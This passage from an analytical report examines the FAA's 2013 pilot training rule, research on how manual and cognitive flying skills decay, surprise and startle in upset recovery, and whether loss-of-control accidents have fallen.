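However, when the FAA reviewed existing AQPs for the 2013 rule, it found that these flexible programmes left out most of the new manoeuvres. The airlines had studied their pilots' work in detail but had mostly not chosen to train for full stalls and upsets, probably because these hardly ever happen. This is a good argument for a common minimum, and the FAA applied the new rule to AQP airlines too. It declined to make AQP compulsory for every airline, partly because of the extra staff and data analysis AQP requires.

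### What pilots practise and what examiners test

The 2013 rule mostly requires training in skills without requiring tests of them. The table shows the requirements as the FAA described them that year.

| Exercise | In compulsory training | In the proficiency check |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery at the first sign of a stall | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery from a full stall | Yes | No |
| Recovery from an upset | Yes | No |
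| Slow flight and unreliable airspeed | Yes | No |
| Instrument departure and arrival | Yes, by hand | Yes, but the pilot may use the autopilot |
| Recovery from a bounced landing | Yes | No |
| Takeoff and landing in gusty crosswinds | Yes | Yes |

In 2011, the FAA proposed testing pilots on recovery from both full stalls and upsets. Atlas Air, a cargo airline, objected that a test would not improve pilots' responses to an upset and would probably do harm. The FAA dropped the test, agreeing that so many variables make a successful recovery somewhat difficult to define.

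ALPA and FlightSafety argued that examiners should not test full stalls, because to reach one a pilot has to fly through every early warning without reacting, which could become a habit. The FAA agreed and kept the existing test, in which pilots recover at the first sign of a stall. It pointed out that the correct response at both stages is to lower the nose first.

This is persuasive for a pilot who understands the first warning, but less so for one who is already confused, as the Colgan captain was when the stick pusher activated. A pilot who knows the correct first move may still be unable to make it while the aircraft is rolling from side to side and an alarm is sounding.

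In its circular, the FAA tells airlines to continue upset training until the pilot meets set criteria, but to keep upsets out of any "jeopardy events", meaning tests that can disqualify a pilot. Pilots may learn more when a mistake can't disqualify them. But the training alone may not distinguish a pilot who needed six attempts from one who needed one, unless the instructor records the number of attempts and someone at the airline reads the record.

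### What happens to a pilot who fails

If a pilot fails a manoeuvre during a proficiency check, the examiner may give extra training on the spot and let the pilot try again. If the performance is still not good enough, the airline cannot use the pilot until he or she passes a check. That section of the eCFR sets no limit on the number of attempts.

Letting pilots retake a failed check is reasonable, because anybody can have a bad day in a simulator, but an airline that looks only at the latest result will overlook a pilot who fails, retrains and passes year after year. The NTSB had noticed this problem before the Colgan crash, when it investigated a 2003 FedEx accident in Memphis. It found that FedEx had focused on pilots' performance on the day of a check and paid little attention to earlier checks. FedEx began to track weak pilots in January 2004, and the NTSB asked the FAA to make every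 airline do the same.

The 2013 rule requires airlines to regularly analyse each pilot's results in training and checks, and the FAA expects them to do so at least once a year. A pilot with repeated failures or clear weaknesses gets training designed around those weaknesses. The airline then monitors the pilot, perhaps through additional checks, until it is satisfied that the problem is gone. The pilot's ordinary training and checks continue on their usual dates.

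The NTSB and the Colgan families worried that airlines would stop tracking pilots as soon as they passed a check. The FAA replied that the regular analysis would catch anyone whose performance declined again. That analysis depends on what the airline has recorded, and the NTSB had found that Colgan's electronic records lacked the detail needed to analyse the captain's pattern of poor performance. The families asked for better records, but the FAA answered that existing practices gave airlines sufficient information, and left the sharing of records between employers to a separate rule. The FAA's confidence is hard to understand, given that poor records had helped hide the captain's weaknesses.

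### Upset training in Europe and at ICAO

The FAA developed its approach to upsets with EASA and ICAO. ICAO sponsored seven meetings on the subject in 2012 and published a manual on upset training in 2014, which the FAA recommends to operators that do this training in real aircraft. ICAO's standards apply to pilots only through the law of the country that regulates their airline.

The American and European rules differ most on training in real aircraft. Two training companies told the FAA that simulators cannot reproduce the stress of losing control, and suggested adding time in specially equipped aircraft or in machines that produce sustained forces. The FAA replied that it did not have enough information to judge whether these methods were safe and effective. It also considered extended envelope training in flight a significant safety risk, and kept that training in the simulator.

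The European Union requires airlines to include upset exercises in pilots' recurrent simulator training. Since December 2019, it has also required new pilots to take an upset course, with at least three hours of instruction in a real aeroplane, before they qualify on their first multi-pilot type. A small training aircraft doesn't handle like an airliner, but it lets pilots feel the forces and alarm of a real upset. But pilots take this course only once, so it does little to maintain the skill twenty years later.

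### What the FAA expected the rule to cost and save

The FAA based its case on 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that killed 601 people and that the new training might have prevented or made less severe. Not all of them involved poor manual flying, because the rule also covered monitoring and runway safety. In 2006, for example, a Comair crew took off from the wrong runway, and 49 people died. In 1994 the rudder of USAir 427 moved to its limit, most likely in the opposite direction to the crew's command, and 132 people died. It is uncertain how much upset training would have helped that crew. The FAA allowed for such doubts by scoring how effective the rule would have been in each accident and by taking account of other new rules aimed at the same accidents.

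Several airlines argued that the 22-year accident period was too long because flying had become much safer. The FAA recalculated with only ten years of accidents, and its estimate of the benefits rose by about 17 percent, probably because a few very deadly crashes, including Colgan, happened late in the 22 years. American Airlines Flight 587 alone accounted for 265 of the 601 deaths, so the estimate can only be a rough guide to the rule's benefits.

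The costs are easier to estimate. The FAA assumed that a simulator would cost $500 an hour, plus the instructor. It also estimated that the rule would cost $323.1 million from 2019 to 2028, in 2012 dollars, if the simulator rate were $550 an hour, and $332.4 million if it were $600. Linear extrapolation from those totals gives about $314 million at the $500 rate. The FAA found that the benefits exceeded the costs even at $600, so it must have valued the benefits at more than $332.4 million.

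If raising the simulator rate by $50 an hour adds $9.3 million to the cost, the FAA was expecting about 186,000 hours of simulator time over the decade. At $500 an hour, that comes to $93 million, less than a third of the total. Most of the rest presumably pays for pilots' and instructors' time, along with ground school and paperwork.

Spread over ten years, $314 million is about $31 million a year, or roughly $350 to $520 per pilot if the airlines employed between 60,000 and 90,000 pilots. The rule affected 83 airlines, and the burden was heavier for some small ones. Of the 22 small airlines with enough data, the FAA expected two to face costs above one percent of annual revenue. It considered exempting small airlines or giving them two more years to comply, but decided against both because small airlines had also had crashes.

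The FAA may have underestimated the total cost. It timed the exercises in an Airbus A330 simulator with two of its own pilots, both current and qualified on the aircraft. Pilots who rarely fly by hand could take longer, especially if they have to continue until they are proficient. The agency also assumed that airlines could fit the exercises into existing training days, with no extra hotels or flights. However, it found that the benefits would still exceed the costs if every pilot needed another day. Even at double the estimate, the cost would be at most about $1,000 per pilot per year, which is small compared with a pilot's salary.

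## Deciding which skills to test and how often

A regulator that requires practice has to choose which skills to cover and how long pilots may go between sessions. Both choices should depend on skill decay, the loss of a learned skill through lack of use, because the skills that fade soonest need the most frequent practice. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how people forget flying skills, and they know a fair amount about which skills fade first but little about how many months it takes.

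### Four months without flying

Flying on instruments takes hand-eye skill, to scan the displays and move the controls. It also takes cognitive skill, to remember procedures, picture where the aircraft is, do mental arithmetic and recognise when something is wrong. In *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (1971), Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots' hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

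Mengelkoch and colleagues therefore advised regulators that pilots should learn hand-eye skills well and then practise them occasionally, but practise cognitive skills more often, however well they first learned them. Casner and colleagues see this advice reflected in the general American rules on recent experience. A pilot may go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual rules without passengers, but may not fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

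The airline rules nearly reverse this, because they require takeoffs and landings, which are largely hand-eye work, far more often than practice with false airspeed readings.

Airline pilots rarely stop flying for four months, and they are supposed to check what the automation does. If that checking maintains their cognitive skills, the 1971 result may hardly apply to them.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

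Casner and colleagues recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from American carriers. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, including 623 in the previous year. Each took part for about five hours, mostly in a NASA simulator. The copilot was working with the researchers and carried out tasks on request, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

The researchers tested hand-eye skills by varying the automation while the pilots followed a programmed route. The pilots flew with all the automation on, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and then from raw data, setting the thrust themselves. The researchers counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude or 10 knots from an assigned speed.

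Most pilots coped well. While descending towards the airport, they missed 5 of 48 altitude assignments when flying by hand, with or without the flight director, and one of 48 with full automation. The difference was not statistically significant. On the final approach, flown from raw data, one pilot strayed too far from the runway's centreline and two from the descent path, but they quickly noticed and went around. The pilots had kept much of this skill even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the flight director off.

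The pilots had more trouble with speed. Steering by hand with the autothrottle on, they missed 11 of 48 speed assignments during the descent. The researchers suspected a problem with the autothrottle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot was off. The Asiana crew had misunderstood their autothrottle in the same situation. During go-arounds, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the hand-flown conditions and only 2 of 32 in the other. The worse result appears under raw data flying in the published table but under flying with the flight director and autothrottle in the text, so it is unclear which was harder.

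The researchers then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by VOR, which uses ground-based radio beacons. A pilot using VOR has to track the aircraft's progress and reset the equipment at each waypoint. All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in VOR navigation, but none still practised it.

Only one pilot completed the task without an error. Fifteen could tune the beacon correctly, so nearly all of them would have passed a test that covered only operating the radio. They had more difficulty keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had read from the chart and said aloud. Four did not set the final approach course and ended up at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they had to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after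 going around.

The last part of the experiment tested diagnosis. The researchers switched off the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures and then introduced three faults without warning.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude | 13 |
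| Pilot's heading display was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading | 9 |
| All airspeed displays were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

Noticing a fault was not enough to keep pilots at their altitude. Seven of the eleven who checked another altimeter still strayed, as did all five who did not check.

The airspeed failure resembled the start of the Air France accident, except that the readings did not recover. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Eight pilots resolved the problem after at most two stall warnings, while the other eight had between four and thirteen. Almost all the pilots eventually identified the fault, but doing so after ten stall warnings is too late to be much use.

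Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Seven people are too few to show that such training is useless, but the researchers suggested, plausibly, that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. Casner and two colleagues had raised the same concern in a 2013 study of emergency training.

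### Whether monitoring counts as practice

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts had drifted from the flight 20 percent of the time when everything was automated, compared with 7 percent when they flew from raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

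Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and may lose them if they don't. This would help regulators, because any pilot who paid attention would get practice on every flight at no extra cost. But the evidence is a correlation among 16 pilots, and the causation could run the other way. A pilot who finds navigation difficult might lose track of the flight and then start thinking about something else. The researchers also doubted that people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

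A more basic limitation of the experiment is that the researchers tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores for comparison, so they could not measure skill decay. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing a false airspeed reading. They need training either way, but the distinction matters when a regulator decides how often to test. Pilots who have forgotten a skill need more frequent refreshers, but more frequent testing won't give those who never learned it the better teaching they need.

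### Evidence that hand control fades too

Other research gives more cause for concern about pilots' hand-flying. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports the grades of 30 American airline pilots on five manoeuvres, flown from raw data without the autothrottle or a briefing. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest American pilot qualification. The average grade was highest for takeoffs, at 3.2, and was below 2.4 for holding, in which the aircraft flies a set pattern while it waits.

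All of the pilots had agreed beforehand, at least somewhat, that they could handle an engine failure on takeoff, an instrument approach and a go-around using only raw data. Nearly 80 percent said they often practised basic instrument skills.

Recent practice appears to matter more than a long career. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots just after a proficiency check that none of them had failed. They flew an approach and go-around by hand in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no flight director or autothrottle. Examiners judged 22 percent of the pilots tolerable but notably weaker than the rest.

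Total flying hours did not predict how well the pilots flew. But those who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept a steadier speed, with a correlation of 0.44 after Ebbatson allowed for total hours. That accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed control. He compared recent practice with dozens of performance measures, so a few of his 12 significant results were probably flukes. The speed result is probably not a fluke, since it was the strongest. The possibility that good pilots choose to fly by hand more often is harder to rule out.

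*Flying the Needles* (2016) used a larger, randomly selected sample of 126 pilots. Long-haul pilots flew a raw data approach less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. Gillen had found no significant difference between pilots of large and small airliners, but only 12 of his pilots flew large ones, so the larger study is more convincing.

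These results can be reconciled with the 747 experiment. Casner and colleagues ignored any altitude error under 300 feet, so a pilot could fly quite roughly and still have no recorded errors. Ebbatson measured small movements of the controls and gave his pilots a harder task. Without practice, manual control probably declines but doesn't collapse, and speed control may decline first.

Hand-eye and cognitive skills are also harder to separate than the 1971 experiment suggests. To fly a holding pattern, a pilot has to work out how to join it, time each leg and correct for the wind, so low grades for holding could reflect poor planning as much as poor steering. Ebbatson thought that pilots struggling to keep up mentally would check each instrument less often and let the speed drift. If so, an examiner who saw the wrong speed would not know whether the pilot's hand-eye or cognitive skill had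 failed.

### How quickly a skill fades

To measure skill decay directly, researchers have to train people, stop them practising and test them later. Working pilots can't give up flying for six months to take part in an experiment, so *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks* (Wijlens, Zaal and Pool, 2020) used 38 beginners, nearly all students at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

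The students learned to keep a simulated airliner's pitch and roll on target with a sidestick. The researchers modelled an aircraft close to a stall at 41,000 feet, which made it hard to control. Each student made 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. One group then returned after six months, another after three and six months, and another after two, four and six months.

Every group of students was significantly worse at its first retest, but the groups tested after two, three and six months did not differ significantly. Within two months, the students had apparently lost most of the skill they were going to lose. The researchers had expected them to keep the skill at first and then lose it at an increasing rate.

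The students also recovered quickly. Five practice runs, which took seven and a half minutes, were enough to bring a group back to its old standard after two months, but not after three. Wijlens and colleagues saw this as slight evidence that short, frequent refreshers work better than long, rare ones. But at the six-month test, students who had returned for refreshers did not do significantly better than students who had not. With only 12 or 13 people in each group, a few unusually good or bad performers could have hidden a real benefit.

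If airline pilots forgot as these students did, a regulator would gain little by moving a test from every 24 months to every 12. Most of the loss would happen within the first 12 months, and only a refresher every couple of months would prevent it. But the students were beginners with four days' training, and they probably forget faster than people who have flown for twenty years. They also practised only hand-eye skill, so the experiment cannot show how fast pilots lose the ability to navigate or diagnose a fault.

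### The exponential model

A formula seems to offer a way around the missing data. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses exponential decay, in which a person loses the same fraction of the remaining skill every month:

R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt)

R(0) is the pilot's skill straight after training, R(t) is the skill left after t months without practice, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which skill fades. Leonidov wants pilots to keep at least 80 percent of their original skill and writes that cognitive skills decline by about 30 percent in four months without practice.

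These two figures are enough to calculate a practice interval. If 70 percent of the skill remains after four months, then 0.70 = e^(−4λ), so λ = −ln(0.70)/4, or about 0.089 a month. The skill falls to 80 percent after ln(1/0.80)/0.089, or about 2.5 months. A regulator who trusted the model would require practice five times a year.

The 30 percent figure has no good source. Leonidov credits it to Casner and colleagues, who did not measure loss over time. The four-month interval may come from the 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe without giving a percentage.

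Leonidov doesn't use the figure in his calculation either. He supposes that pilots lose 50 percent of their skill in four months, which gives a decay rate of 0.17 per month and an interval of only 1.3 months between training sessions. In a table in the same paper, he recommends 2.5 to 3 months at that rate, although by his formula pilots would then retain only 60 to 65 percent of their skill. He settles on basic simulator sessions every three months, partly because monthly training would be impractical, and acknowledges that nobody has tested his programme.

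Over longer periods, the formula gives losses that are hard to believe. At the rate of 0.089, a pilot would have about 12 percent of the skill left after 24 months. Working pilots do forget things between tests, but they don't become near-beginners. The 747 pilots no longer practised VOR navigation at all, yet 15 of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it.

Part of the explanation is that t counts months without any practice, not months between tests. A pilot who sees the instruments every week and flies some approaches by hand is not two years out of practice when the next test comes round.

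The formula also lets skill fall towards zero, whereas the Delft students levelled off. Adding a floor, a level below which skill does not fall, would allow for this. Suppose the floor is 60 percent and the pilot still has 70 percent after four months. The part above the floor has shrunk from 40 points to 10, so λ is about 0.35. The 60 percent is only an illustration, but a floor that high greatly changes the long-term prediction.

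| Assumption | λ per month | Months until 80 percent remains | Left after 4 months | Left after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent lost in 4 months | 0.089 | 2.5 | 70% | 12% |
| 50 percent lost in 4 months | 0.173 | 1.3 | 50% | 2% |
| Leonidov's rate for hand-eye skills | 0.05 | 4.5 | 82% | 30% |
| 30 percent lost in 4 months, with a floor of 60 percent | 0.347 | 2.0 | 70% | 60% |

The first and last rows are the same at four months but differ by 48 percentage points at two years. A regulator therefore can't predict from a single measurement how much skill people would lose over a long interval. Researchers would have to test people after several gaps, including long ones.

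How well people learned a skill affects how fast they lose it, and one average rate for all pilots hides this. The Delft students lost more of their control of roll, which they had learned more slowly, than of pitch. The formula also has no term for relearning. A pilot who needs five minutes to recover a skill is much better off than one who needs five hours, provided the emergency leaves enough time to recover it.

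The 80 percent threshold compares pilots with their own past performance, so an excellent pilot could fall below it and still be safe, while one who barely passed the last test could be dangerous without falling below it. It is also unclear what 80 percent of the ability to diagnose a fault would mean. A regulator would do better to define what the pilot must achieve, such as recognising a false airspeed reading before the stall warning sounds.

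### Setting the content and the interval

The evidence supports testing diagnosis and navigation more often than hand control. Pilots in the 1971 experiment lost cognitive skills sooner than hand control, and the 747 pilots made their most serious errors when they had to keep track of the route or interpret false readings. Hours spent supervising the automation did not reliably prevent these errors. The evidence on decay is thin because it comes largely from one old experiment, but the case for frequent testing does not depend entirely on forgetting. If experienced pilots can't do something they may have to do in an emergency, a regulator has good reason to test it soon and often, at least until they can.

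More frequent tests of these skills need not be very expensive. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain them. An airline could give pilots short diagnosis exercises on a desktop computer between their visits to a full flight simulator, where they would still have to show that they could diagnose a fault while flying the aircraft.

Examiners should still test hand control but concentrate on the skills that seem to fade, which are flying from raw data and controlling speed with the thrust levers, preferably while the pilot has something else to think about. Testing everyone at a fixed interval makes less sense because recent practice varies so much. The pilots in Ebbatson's study had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the previous month. A regulator could require an earlier test for pilots who had flown few approaches without the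 flight director and autothrottle, many of whom would probably be on long-haul routes.

Nobody yet knows whether pilots should be tested on diagnosis and navigation every three, six or twelve months. Six months would be a reasonable starting point, because American captains already have a check or a simulator course that often. Airlines could then randomly assign pilots to different intervals and compare their first attempts at an unfamiliar fault, before any briefing or practice. The regulator could safely lengthen the interval if pilots did as well after twelve months as after six, and would have evidence for shortening it if they were already struggling at six.

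## Making sure the test measures real fallback ability

A pilot can pass every check on time and still be unable to take over in an emergency. The pilot may have known what the examiner was going to do, learned the wrong response, or practised in a simulator that behaves differently from the aircraft. Or the examiner may have graded the flying without finding out whether the pilot could notice a problem unprompted. The FAA and various researchers have proposed remedies for these faults, although some conflict with each other.

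### Emergencies that arrive on cue

In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested how much pilots' success depends on emergencies looking the way they do in training. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies were familiar, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar ways, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Pilots also took longer to respond when the emergencies came as a surprise, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects*.

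The pilots evidently knew the procedures but were worse at recognising when one applied. Geven described recognising this as a skill people have to learn. A predictable check hardly tests that skill, because everyone in the simulator knows an engine is about to fail.

Landman, Groen and colleagues pointed out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017) that Casner, Geven and Williams did not report whether their pilots had felt surprised. Landman's team ran a more tightly controlled experiment. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from upsets and stalls, then each went through the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. In the surprise version, the pilots believed they were judging simulated illusions. Just as the stall began, the researchers asked them to look away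 from the instruments and rate how sick they felt.

The researchers checked whether pilots followed four steps of the FAA's recovery procedure, such as pushing the nose down first and disengaging the autothrottle early. Fourteen of the 20 pilots followed fewer steps when surprised, including five who followed three fewer, and nobody followed more. Distraction probably explains part of the drop, since the pilots were looking elsewhere. The researchers also could not train the pilots to full proficiency, and pilots who had learned the procedure better might follow more of it when surprised.

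All 20 pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of altitude. An examiner who checked only whether the aircraft recovered would have passed everyone both times and missed a large difference in technique. Recovery matters more than technique, but a pilot who recovers from one stall with poor technique may not recover from a worse one.

Surprise is also different from startle, the body's stress reaction to something sudden and threatening. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 professional pilots flew eight scenarios, including a lightning strike, a cargo shift and a blank flight display, while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even. They sorted more slowly when they reported being more startled, but surprise had no significant effect.

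Sorting numbers is very different from recovering from a stall, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier experiment. The pilots also rated their own reactions afterwards, and those who had struggled may have remembered being more startled than they were. Still, the result suggests that a test should include something alarming as well as something puzzling, because a pilot might cope with one but not the other.

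### Varied practice

Researchers in Delft tested varied practice as a remedy with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. All the pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten of them faced the failures in a mixed order and with changing details, and at first knew only that something would go wrong. The other ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on.

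Both groups then faced a new situation in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. The assignment was not fully random, because the researchers had moved a few experienced pilots into the predictable group to balance the two. But that should have helped the predictable group, which did worse.

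Varied practice did not make pilots better at handling surprises in general. When the airspeed display slowly went wrong, a fault neither group had practised, they did about equally well. The varied group had apparently learned how engine power, speed and rudder affect one another, and could apply this to a new combination of failures. A regulator therefore can't assume that pilots who cope with one surprise will cope with any other. The test also came soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasts.

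During practice, the pilots in the varied group had taken longer to identify the failures. An airline that judged its training by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the predictable version, even though most pilots trained that way were then unable to land on the runway.

### Keeping the scenario secret

The FAA already recommends some of this for upset training. Its circular advises airlines not to tell pilots that an upset is coming in realistic scenarios, and to have many possible events available, because pilots will otherwise anticipate them. It also recommends practice in cloud and at night. Industry and government experts had studied 18 accidents and incidents in which pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing, and in 17 of them the pilots could not see outside references. Pilots had commonly practised recovering from unusual attitudes in clear conditions, where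 seeing the horizon makes it much easier to tell the aircraft's attitude.

The FAA keeps upsets out of tests that can disqualify a pilot, partly because pilots would otherwise have an incentive to warn their colleagues about what to expect. This makes it difficult to surprise pilots in a test. They can lose their place on the roster if they fail a proficiency check, so a surprise scenario may be common knowledge within a week.

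Drawing test scenarios at random from a large pool would reduce the problem. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) argues that modern aircraft can get into more states than any set of checklists can cover, so the pool would need to include unfamiliar combinations of faults. But some scenarios would be harder than others, so a pilot who failed a hard one could fairly complain.

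It may be better to use surprises to test the airline's training rather than the individual pilot. Each pilot would meet an unannounced fault at the start of a session. The result wouldn't affect the pilot's qualification, and the airline would report the pooled results to the regulator. The First Look assessments in some American training programmes could serve as a model. The regulator would learn whether pilots can cope, and pilots would have little reason to spoil the scenario for others. The regulator would still need ordinary checks to find individuals who can't fly well enough.

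The 2013 training rule doesn't require a surprise of this kind. After the Colgan crash, the NTSB asked for training in full stalls that were unexpected and involved the autopilot disconnecting, as the FAA noted when it issued the rule. The FAA instead required a guided full stall, which is a sensible way to teach the recovery, but the pilot presumably knows the stall is coming.

### American Airlines 587

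Unannounced scenarios don't help if pilots have learned the wrong response. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, met wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft, soon after taking off from New York. The first officer reacted with unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal movements. These overloaded the tail fin, and it broke off. All 260 people on board died, along with five on the ground.

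The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer, American Airlines Flight 587* (2004) examined the airline's upset training as well as the aircraft. It found that the first officer tended to overreact to wake turbulence, according to the FAA's list of findings (2022). But the airline's ground school had encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help control roll during upsets, including those caused by wake turbulence. One simulator exercise, which involved an excessive bank angle, could also have given him an exaggerated idea of wake turbulence's effects and taught him to associate it with aggressive recoveries.

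The NTSB wrote only that the exercise "could have" had this effect, and it also blamed the design of the A300-600's rudder system. Still, the case shows a problem that more frequent testing would not fix. Examiners generally grade pilots against the response the airline teaches, so if that response is dangerous, the pilots who learned it best will get the highest marks. The stall tests before the Colgan crash had the same flaw because they discouraged pilots from lowering the nose.

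The remedy is to have people outside the airline check what it teaches. The FAA's current recovery steps for upsets came from five manufacturers, including Airbus and Boeing, and a manufacturer's own procedure for its aircraft takes precedence. Pilots should consider using the rudder to help with roll only if the normal roll controls are ineffective, and the FAA warns that too much rudder can overload the aircraft's structure. A mistake in a shared procedure could spread to every airline, but many more engineers and test pilots can catch it first.

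### Simulators and stalls

A real stall may feel quite different from a simulated one, even to a pilot with the right technique. ICAO's *Academic Upset Training*, a set of slides for airline pilots, describes simulators' cues for the forces of a violent manoeuvre as "seriously lacking". Most simulators can tilt and jolt the cockpit, but they can't make a pilot feel heavier or lighter for more than a moment.

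Recovering from a stall may require a hard push on the controls. In a real aircraft, the pilot would feel light in the seat, and loose objects might float around the cockpit. Airline pilots spend their careers avoiding such movements for the sake of their passengers, and the FAA warns that they have to overcome this inhibition in an upset. Because a simulator doesn't reproduce the feeling of lightness, a pilot who pushes firmly in one hasn't shown that he or she would do so in the air. The FAA suggests that pilots imagine the missing sensations, but this is a weak substitute.

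The other problem is the mathematical model that determines how the simulated aircraft responds. The 2016 simulator standards dealt with much of this, but every simulator still has limits beyond which it may respond differently from the aircraft. The 2013 rule therefore requires instructors and examiners to learn the limits of the simulators they use. The FAA also advises airlines to test each upset scenario beforehand to make sure it stays mostly within those limits.

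It is less clear how accurate a stall model has to be. According to U of T Engineering News, a University of Toronto team studied this by training 15 volunteers from three Canadian airlines on different stall models. Five practised on the most representative model, five on one with exaggerated effects and five on one with weaker effects. All 15 then took a test on the most representative model. Groups of five are too small to settle the question, but a large airline could repeat the experiment with hundreds of pilots during their normal training.

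### Testing whether pilots notice

The Colgan and Asiana crews got into trouble because they did not notice their speed falling. The NTSB described a "significant breakdown" in the Colgan pilots' monitoring. A check that grades recovery from an obvious emergency would not have revealed this weakness in monitoring.

The 2013 rule requires airlines to include monitoring in their scenario training. In its circular on upsets, the FAA expects the pilot who isn't flying to call out any departure from the intended path promptly, though it doesn't define "promptly." If the other pilot doesn't respond, the monitoring pilot should suggest a correction and then take the controls if necessary. The FAA reports that in many loss-of-control accidents, the monitoring pilot may have understood the situation better than the one flying. Testing has to cover whether the monitoring pilot speaks up, as well as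 whether they notice the problem.

Existing checks can also hide weak manual flying. Leonidov objects that they don't consistently assess manual flying separately from managing the automation, and a pilot who examined others told government auditors that most candidates turn on the autopilot as soon as they can. If the examiner gives one overall result, a pilot who programs the computer well may pass despite flying poorly by hand.

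Separate marks for flying, managing the automation and monitoring would make this harder. To test monitoring, an examiner could secretly ask one pilot to let the speed drift or disable the autothrottle, then record how many knots the aircraft loses before the other pilot speaks up. A standard could require a pilot to speak up before the speed falls by, say, five knots.

A measure like this would miss pilots who notice a problem but keep quiet. In the Delft experiment, eight of the 20 pilots never named the rudder failure, although all of them later said they had noticed the aircraft becoming harder to control. Those pilots were flying alone, but in an airliner the other pilot needs to hear about the problem, so an examiner could reasonably treat silence as a failure.

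### Whether accidents have fallen

If compulsory training works, fewer crews should lose control of their aircraft. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, counted 30 loss-of-control accidents worldwide from 2012 to 2016, according to Leonidov. Twenty-seven of them were fatal, killing 949 people. In 2025 IATA counted none, for only the second time on record, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

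Luck alone is unlikely to explain this. If accidents still happened independently at the earlier average of six a year, the chance of a year with none would be e^(−6), or about one in 400. Something has probably improved since 2016, but the figures don't show what, or whether the improvement began before the training became compulsory in 2019.

ICAO's figures for the same year look quite different. Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* attributes nearly a third of the 2025 fatal accidents in ICAO's five high-risk categories to loss of control. The two organisations must classify accidents differently or count different flights. IATA's table, reproduced by Avionews, lists only eight fatal accidents in total for 2025, so moving one or two between categories would change the shares considerably.

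Total deaths are an even less useful measure. The risk of dying on a flight, as IATA (2026) calculates it, rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, though IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025. Two crashes accounted for more than 77 percent of the deaths on board that year. One was a collision with a military helicopter over Washington, which provides little evidence of whether pilots can recover from a stall.

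These are also worldwide figures, while the FAA's rule covers only American airlines, where fatal stalls were already very rare. ICAO's slides list eight known full stalls at those airlines over seven years, ending about when the rule took effect. The crews recovered from all eight, so even perfect training could not have improved the recovery rate.

The slides also estimate how reliable pilots need to be. Crews get a stall warning about once in 100,000 flight hours and a full stall about once in 10 million. To keep unrecovered stalls down to one in a billion hours, pilots can fail to recover from one full stall in 100:

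1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

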